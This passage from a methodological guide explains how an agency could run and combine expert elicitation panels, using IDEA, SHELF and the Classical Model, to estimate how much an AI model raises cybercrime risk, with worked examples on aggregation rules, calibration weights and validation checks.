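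### Why IDEA adds a second private round

Discussion is still useful because an expert who misreads a question or hasn't heard of a relevant case can't correct the problem alone. When experts talk, they explain the evidence behind their estimates and have to compare reasons that may have seemed convincing in private. For example, a panel member who gives a high estimate because the model wrote working attack code may learn from an incident responder that most attacks fail at a later step.

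IDEA is designed to get these benefits while limiting the pressure to agree. In *Structured Expert Judgment*, Anca Hanea, one of its developers, explained to Vorbach that experts estimate before they talk because people who have worked out their own number become invested in it and need a good argument before they will change it. The protocol in effect uses anchoring on purpose, by making each expert's anchor their own estimate rather than the first one they hear. The facilitator then shows a plot of all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why a number might be low or high without having to say which one is theirs.

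Experts make their second estimates privately because people don't always say what they believe in a meeting. Hanea gives the example of someone who nods vigorously at a boss's opinion but, once alone, leaves their own estimate unchanged. The group doesn't have to reach agreement, so the discussion can stop when nobody has anything new to add. Keeping both rounds also lets the statistician see who changed their estimate and by how much. If the panel has answered calibration questions, the statistician can check whether the discussion made the answers better or only more alike.

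Some experts will defend a bad first estimate because they are invested in it. This did little damage in Becker's experiment because the less accurate people were more willing to revise their estimates. It would do more damage on a panel whose most stubborn member is also the most mistaken.

Trials of IDEA are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of talking. In a natural-resources trial that Hemming and her co-authors published in 2018, 76 people in eight randomly assigned groups forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individual members, and both improved in the second round. But everyone followed the same protocol, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions rather than discussing them. Hanea and colleagues, reviewing several IDEA data sets, say that discussion usually improves group judgements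 and can improve individual ones, but that there is little evidence on whether this outweighs the dependence it creates between experts' judgements.

### How far panels move

*Scalable Delphi*, which repeated the ransom study with simulated experts, also measured how much each panel's estimates converged between its two rounds. The first two columns of figures give an index of the spread of each panel's estimates. The last column gives the share of written reasons, over both rounds, that mentioned the panel's average or the feedback.

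| Panel | First round | Second round | Fall | Reasons that mention the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.6% |
| Five personas on Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% | 50% |
| Five personas on GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% | 46% |

The human experts kept about three-quarters of their original disagreement, which suggests that the second private round protected it. The Opus personas lost more than half of theirs. Disagreement among the GPT-5.1 personas fell by the smallest proportion, but they had very little disagreement to begin with. The figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the right answers.

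The last column matters for facilitators because the human experts also moved towards the group but almost never gave that as a reason. An agency that looks for conformity only in the written explanations will miss most of it. Comparing the two rounds of estimates is more reliable, especially when someone has made a large change without citing new evidence.

### The case for consensus and the case for silence

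SHELF and the Classical Model handle discussion in opposite ways, and each has a reasonable argument against IDEA's compromise.

In SHELF, as Soares and colleagues describe it, a trained facilitator takes each expert's first estimates one to one, and the group then usually meets in person. The main argument for having the group agree on a distribution, rather than combining the estimates with a formula, is that the group can consider the reasons behind the numbers. Suppose one incident responder shows that seven colleagues have relied on a report with a serious error. The group can decide to disregard the report, whereas if the seven revise their estimates only halfway in private, an average will still contain half of the error. An agreed distribution also gives the decision-maker one answer that the whole panel has examined and is prepared to defend.

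Experts may agree because they are tired, polite or outranked. The facilitator's question about a rational, impartial observer helps, because nobody has to give up a private opinion to answer it. But the result still depends heavily on the facilitator's skill, and Hanea and colleagues knew of no study measuring a facilitator's influence in such panels. They cite one test of SHELF in which three experts' agreed estimate was better than any of their initial ones. This is promising, but a test with three experts is weak evidence. Later versions of SHELF use an average if the experts cannot agree.

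Defenders of the Classical Model prefer to avoid this dependence by not having experts discuss their estimates. A confident speaker then can't sway the result, and experts give their estimates alone, just as they did when answering the questions that set their calibration scores and weights. This approach also takes less time, and the facilitator needs to understand how the analyst will combine the answers but doesn't need to know how to manage an argument. Experts can still meet beforehand to discuss the wording of the questions and the general issues.

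Without a later discussion, though, mistakes that people would notice only by comparing answers stay in the data. In the ransom study, for example, most of the simulated experts started from the wrong average. A weighting scheme would have caught this only if the calibration questions had contained the same trap. Experts also give written reasons in the Classical Model, but nobody gets to challenge those reasons.

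The agency's choice depends on which failure it fears more. IDEA suits it well because its questions are new and its panel comes from three professions that use words differently, so misunderstandings are likely. A panel of specialists in the same subject who have answered similar questions for years gains less from discussion, so the Classical Model would be a natural choice. SHELF makes most sense when the decision-maker has an experienced facilitator and needs one distribution that the experts can defend together.

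### Private answers can share an error

Estimating privately stops experts from influencing one another during the exercise, but it doesn't make them independent if they have spent years reading the same papers.

Experts on AI risk can make the same mistakes even when they estimate privately. The field is young, a few companies hold most of the evidence about the newest models, and many specialists have worked for those companies or with the same small group of testing organisations. They read the same evaluations and often know one another. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetings. That doesn't make them wrong, but if an argument popular in that movement is mistaken, it is likely to affect many of their estimates.

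The variance formula gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each panel member's error has two parts: one from a source they all rely on, typically 6 points, and a personal one, typically 8 points. Together they give a typical error of 10 points, because 6² + 8² = 10². The shared part accounts for 36/100 of the variance, so ρ is 0.36.

| Panel | Typical error of the average |
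|---|---|
| 8 experts with one shared source | 6.6 points |
| 16 experts with the same shared source | 6.3 points |
| 8 experts, four relying on each of two unrelated sources | 5.1 points |

Doubling the panel hardly helps, since averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes. Finding four people who learned about the subject differently helps much more, as long as their source is about as good as the panel's. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports similar advice from theory, that a group adds most when its members' knowledge overlaps least. It also cites evidence that groups of similar people become more confident without becoming more accurate.

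Before it confirms the panel, the agency should ask candidates about their employers, funders and close collaborators, and which two or three sources most shape their view of the question. If five of the eight name the same red-team report, the agency can replace someone or at least tell the deputy director that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The briefing pack creates some of this overlap because everyone receives the same documents. It is usually still worth using, since uninformed experts make larger errors. The facilitator can limit the overlap's effect by including sources that disagree, leaving out other panels' estimates, and asking each member to add evidence from their own work.

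### A running order for the session

The agency's eight members discuss their 11 questions in one three-hour video call. The timings are a suggestion.

1. **The week before.** Each member reads the briefing, restates the questions in their own words, and privately sends the facilitator their estimates with short reasons. The statistician plots the answers without names, and nobody sees the plots until all eight have replied.
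2. **First 10 minutes.** The facilitator explains that the aim is to exchange reasons, not to agree, and that nobody has to reveal or defend their own number.
3. **Next 20 minutes.** The panel clears up any question that members have read differently, and the statistician corrects the wording on screen.
4. **Next 60 minutes.** The panel discusses the three questions with the widest disagreement. The facilitator asks what could justify a low answer and then a high one, invites the quieter members to speak early, and asks what evidence only one person has seen.
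5. **Break of 10 minutes.**
6. **Next 60 minutes.** The panel takes three more questions in the same way. If nearly everyone agrees on one of them, the facilitator asks a member to argue the opposite.
7. **Last 20 minutes.** Members raise new evidence or doubts about the other five questions.
8. **Within two days.** Each member privately sends a second set of estimates and notes what changed their mind, or why nothing did. The statistician keeps both sets.

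## Combining the estimates and checking them

After the call, the statistician has eight second-round estimates for each question, but the deputy director wants one. The decision can depend on how the statistician combines them. Suppose the safeguards are worth their cost when the chance of harm is at least 10%, and three experts put that chance at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The agency would require the safeguards if the statistician used the mean, 10.4%, but waive them if the statistician used the median, 1%.

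A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. The statistician converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. Here the odds are 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.4286, and the cube root of their product is 0.0163, so the combined probability is 1.6%. The table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

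| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.35% |

The mean is the right choice if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that person. For small risks, the mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer. The median makes more sense if an extreme answer probably comes from a misread question, a misplaced decimal point or a similar mistake, but it also ignores a lone expert who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds suits cases where experts have weighed the same evidence and disagree about the order of magnitude. But it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities that nobody can check, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

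All three rules give too weak an answer when experts hold separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose two investigators both start from 10%, and each finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 30%. Someone who knew both clues would estimate about 62%, but every rule in the table gives 30%. The experts have to share such evidence in the discussion, because the statistician can't recover it from their numbers.

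On ordinary forecasting questions, the median does slightly better than the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares them using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 with the median and 0.1123 with the mean. Members of the public scored 0.1450 with the median and 0.1586 with the mean, a gap about ten times as large, presumably because more of them gave careless or extreme answers. This supports choosing the median when a panel is large and uneven. It is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, where a high answer that barely affects the median may be the one that matters.

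Ranges need more care than single probabilities. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that there are 20 to 40 active criminal groups, and another is 90% sure that there are 100 to 140. Averaging their limits gives 60 to 90, a range that both consider very unlikely. The statistician should average the two probability distributions instead. The result has one peak around 30 and another around 120, which shows that the experts disagree.

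### When to keep the answers apart

Two peaks may mean that the panel contains two schools of thought. Hanea and colleagues cite Granger Morgan's argument that the decision-maker should then receive a portfolio of estimates instead of a single average. The experts' written reasons show whether the panel is divided in this way. If the expert who said 30% believes that criminals will soon let AI agents run whole attacks, and the other two believe that criminals will use the model only to write code, the combined estimate of 10.4% represents neither view.

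The deputy director still has to decide, which means giving each school some weight. The statistician can tell her how much weight would change the decision. If one school says 1% and the other says 30%, the weighted average passes 10% once she thinks the second school is more than 31% likely to be right. She may find it easier to judge how likely that school is to be right than to judge the probability of an attack. If both estimates are on the same side of 10%, she doesn't need to choose between the schools.

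### How the Classical Model sets weights

So far every expert has counted equally. The Classical Model instead weights experts by their answers to calibration questions. For each question, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, and for a well-calibrated expert the true value falls in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

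**Calibration score.** The analyst counts how often the true value fell in each band and calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the observed share in each band and p is the expected share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

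The **information score** rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to include everyone's answers and calculates Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of that range that each band covers. If the background range is 0 to 100 groups, an expert with percentiles of 20, 40 and 90 scores 0.21, and one with 35, 40 and 45 scores 1.76. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions.

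To weight the experts, the analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, sets the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 100%. The cut-off is often the value that gives the combined panel its best score on the calibration questions. With the cut-off chosen this way, experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe.

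In this invented example, three panel members answer ten calibration questions and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Panel member | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police investigator | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 43% |
| Incident responder | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 57% |
| Model tester | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

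The tester gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Even without a cut-off, the tester's weight would be only 0.3%, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores here differ by a factor of about three. If the three experts now estimate the chance that a group takes control of a network at 30%, 50% and 80%, equal weights give 53% and the performance weights give 41%.

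### Do the weights help?

Experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 professional studies in which 516 experts answered calibration questions. Only 133, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, though most studies had at least one or two who did.

To test whether the differences could be luck, Cooke and his co-authors randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the scrambled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the experts were equally skilled.

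To test whether weights based on these differences improve an estimate, researchers need questions that were not used to set the weights. The true answers to a study's main questions are seldom known in time. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore used cross-validation on 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined estimate on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to the 49 studies, and performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of them. A separate review by Hanea and Nane, covering 322 experts in 63 professional studies, also found that performance weights usually gave better calibrated and more informative results.

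Other researchers doubt that performance weighting is worth the extra work. Hanea and colleagues cite Clemen and Winkler (1999) for evidence that equal weights often do quite well against more sophisticated methods, and they list the value of performance weighting as an open question in the field.

Some details of the 49-study analysis support the doubts about performance weights. On the held-out questions, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. An agency that mainly fears an unexpected bad outcome might reasonably prefer the wider ranges. The advantage of performance weights also depended on having an outstanding expert. Their combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times elsewhere.

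The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analyst used. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate a particular set of weights.

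In the same analysis, combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the prediction error by 29% compared with averaging their medians equally. Weighting the distributions by performance reduced it by 58% against the same baseline, but that requires writing calibration questions.

The agency's statistician should calculate the result with equal weights and with performance weights. If both put the risk on the same side of 10%, the choice between them doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, the deputy director should know that the answer depends on how three or four people did on ten questions. The statistician should not weight people by their own confidence, their colleagues' ratings or how often others cite them. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on anything except past performance on similar tasks.

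### Who sits on the panel

With equal weights, the choice of members largely determines how much influence each profession has on the result. If five of the eight members are police investigators, their estimates get 62.5% of the weight in the mean.

Studies reviewed by Hanea and colleagues suggest that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average. In a smaller group, one outlier can move the result a lot, and above 12, each new member adds very little. Current advice for IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model is to use 4 to 10 experts, plus a few extra in case people drop out. If three of the agency's eight experts dropped out, it would still have five.

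Seniority is a poor basis for choosing experts. Experts earn publications and job titles largely by knowing a subject, but an elicitation also requires them to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar question and judge how far it might mislead them. Few careers give regular feedback on that kind of judgement. Hanea and her co-authors recommend recruiting people who vary in knowledge, experience, age and gender, as a rough substitute for varied ways of thinking.

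Domain experts know how attacks happen and can spot an impossible scenario. But participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought that very few people understand both current AI and a field such as cybercrime. Superforecasters are used to working with base rates and small probabilities, but the workshop didn't settle whether they can judge a narrow technical question, such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack. On a mixed panel, the specialists can explain how an attack would work and the forecasters can ask how often similar attacks have happened before.

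According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the median expert on the LEAP panel expected much less AI progress than the leaders of AI companies did. Since experts have often underestimated AI, the agency needs to hear from the companies. But the companies have a commercial interest in making their products seem both powerful and safe. The agency could have the developer's staff brief its panel and answer factual questions without giving estimates. If it needs the staff's estimates, the statistician should calculate the combined result with and without those estimates.

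Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their Delphi panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that keeping answers anonymous and reporting them only in aggregate limits the effect of individual interests. This should reduce the influence of one person with an unusual motive, but an interest that many members share would still move the average.

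How organisers recruit participants may matter more than the participants' professions. On LEAP, the institute saw no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals. By contrast, the 421 people whose 2025 forecasts Epoch AI helped to score came mostly through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A panel recruited through a police association could lean just as strongly the other way.

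### Calibration questions for AI risk

Good calibration questions resemble the real ones in subject and format. General knowledge questions are a poor substitute, since skill at them may not carry over to an expert's own field. The agency could ask:

- how many ransom attacks the police recorded last quarter, before they publish the figure;
- how many of 100 intrusions in an insurer's closed files ended with the company's systems down;
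- how many of the 30 volunteers with the model will break into the simulated network;
- what a newly released model will score when the testers run it on a cybersecurity benchmark next week.

The first question would be unfair if the investigators on the panel had already seen the figure. The questions should cover police work, incident response and AI, or one profession will have an advantage. Whoever helps write the questions can't also answer them, so the agency needs a ninth specialist to help write them.

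These questions test whether someone can judge common events, but not whether the same person's "1 in 1,000" is right. Suppose an expert gives that answer for 50 separate events whose true probability is 1 in 100. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, so the results would probably not reveal that the expert was wrong by a factor of ten.

The best available evidence on whether near-term forecasting skill carries over to rare harms comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Good forecasters were no more or less worried than bad ones, so the scores can't show which camp is right about extinction, though they don't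 prove that forecasting skill is useless for rare events. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected very powerful AI by 2030 forecast the year's events about as well as people who expected it later.

A good score on calibration questions is therefore a fair reason to trust someone's estimates of the three steps of a break-in, which happen often, but only a weak reason to trust their estimate of a national catastrophe.

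### The record on AI so far

Both groups in the tournament badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
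| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. The group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, but even the medians did not clearly beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and that such questions favour the formula.

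Forecasts made a year ahead have been closer. The respondents whom Epoch AI scored predicted a best result of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They overestimated AI at fixing software faults (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it at using a computer (60% predicted, 72.6% actual). The larger errors came on matters closer to risk and real use, as with the cybersecurity benchmark described earlier. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Respondents also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

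A newer test began in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked both groups to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model. If the pace METR has since reported continues, the year's final figure will be several times the forecast.

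Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the agency should distrust any estimate that depends on AI improving slowly. But it should not simply scale up the panel's estimate of crime, because forecasters overestimated how much AI would help Active Site's novices.

AI systems are now an alternative to superforecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Choosing the bots carefully made a large difference, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

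The agency's questions are different because they are conditional on whether criminals have the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The researchers interviewed for the piece expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top superforecasters. An AI forecaster could therefore give the panel a good estimate of next year's total cybercrime, while the humans judge how much the model in question adds to it.

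### Checks when nobody can see the outcome

If the agency requires the safeguards, nobody will learn how many attacks would have happened without them, so nobody can score the panel's main estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a wider problem with these risk models, which people build to prevent the events that would show whether the models were right. They suggest several partial checks.

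**Sensitivity analysis** means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the agency's invented figures, the model raises a group's yearly chance of success from about 10% to 31%, an uplift of 21 percentage points. The statistician can assume the panel was wrong about one kind of help, reset that quantity to its value without the model, and recalculate the uplift.

| Quantity returned to its value without the model | Uplift |
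|---|---|
| None | 21 points |
| Chance of taking control (60% to 50%) | 17 points |
| Chance of shutting systems down (25% to 20%) | 16 points |
| Attempts per year (6 to 4) | 12 points |
| Chance of getting in (40% to 25%) | 11 points |
| Attempts and chance of getting in | 5 points |

The uplift stays above 10 points if any one of the panel's four estimates is completely wrong, but not if the estimates for attempts and for getting in are both completely wrong. Those two therefore deserve another look from the agency. The table can't reveal a mistake in the formula, such as omitting a route into the network or wrongly assuming that a group's attempts are independent.

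**Checking the baseline** tests part of the formula. The agency's figures imply four successful attacks a year without the model. If police and insurers recorded 15 last year, some quantity is wrong or the chain omits a common route. A match would make the baseline more credible, but not the uplift. Incident records are incomplete, so only a large mismatch is informative.

**Proxy questions** concern events that are related to the harm and whose outcomes will be known soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI will report for 2026. The median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The result will show whether the experts understood the trend in crime, but not how much of the change came from AI, and an expert could get the total right for the wrong reasons.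 The agency could choose a closer proxy, such as the number of accounts the developer closes for attempted intrusions in the first three months, although that number also depends on how hard the developer looks for them.

**A second panel** shows whether the answer depends on who was chosen for the first. In SaferAI's malware study, two groups given the same task differed by up to 34 points, which a single group could not have revealed. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing rankings. Two panels may disagree about the total damage and still agree that identity checks would prevent more of it than closer monitoring, and a regulator choosing between the two measures needs only the ranking. Agreement can still mislead. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both wrongly judged an early Olympiad gold unlikely.

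**An uplift study** is the strongest check, but it usually covers only one step. The agency's trial measures how often volunteers get into a network, so the facilitator can ask each panel member to predict the result before seeing it. If the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +44, a member who expected the model to raise the success rate by 60 points has probably misjudged how much it helps. The trial is too small to rule out a prediction of 5 or 40 points. It also can't test the panel's estimates of how many groups will try to get in, or of what happens after one succeeds.

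The panel also needs the trial's result as evidence, so the facilitator should collect the predictions first, then release the result, then ask for final estimates of the later steps. If the result arrives after the panel has finished, the statistician can compare it with the original prediction and ask the members to reconsider any estimate that relied on the same reasoning.
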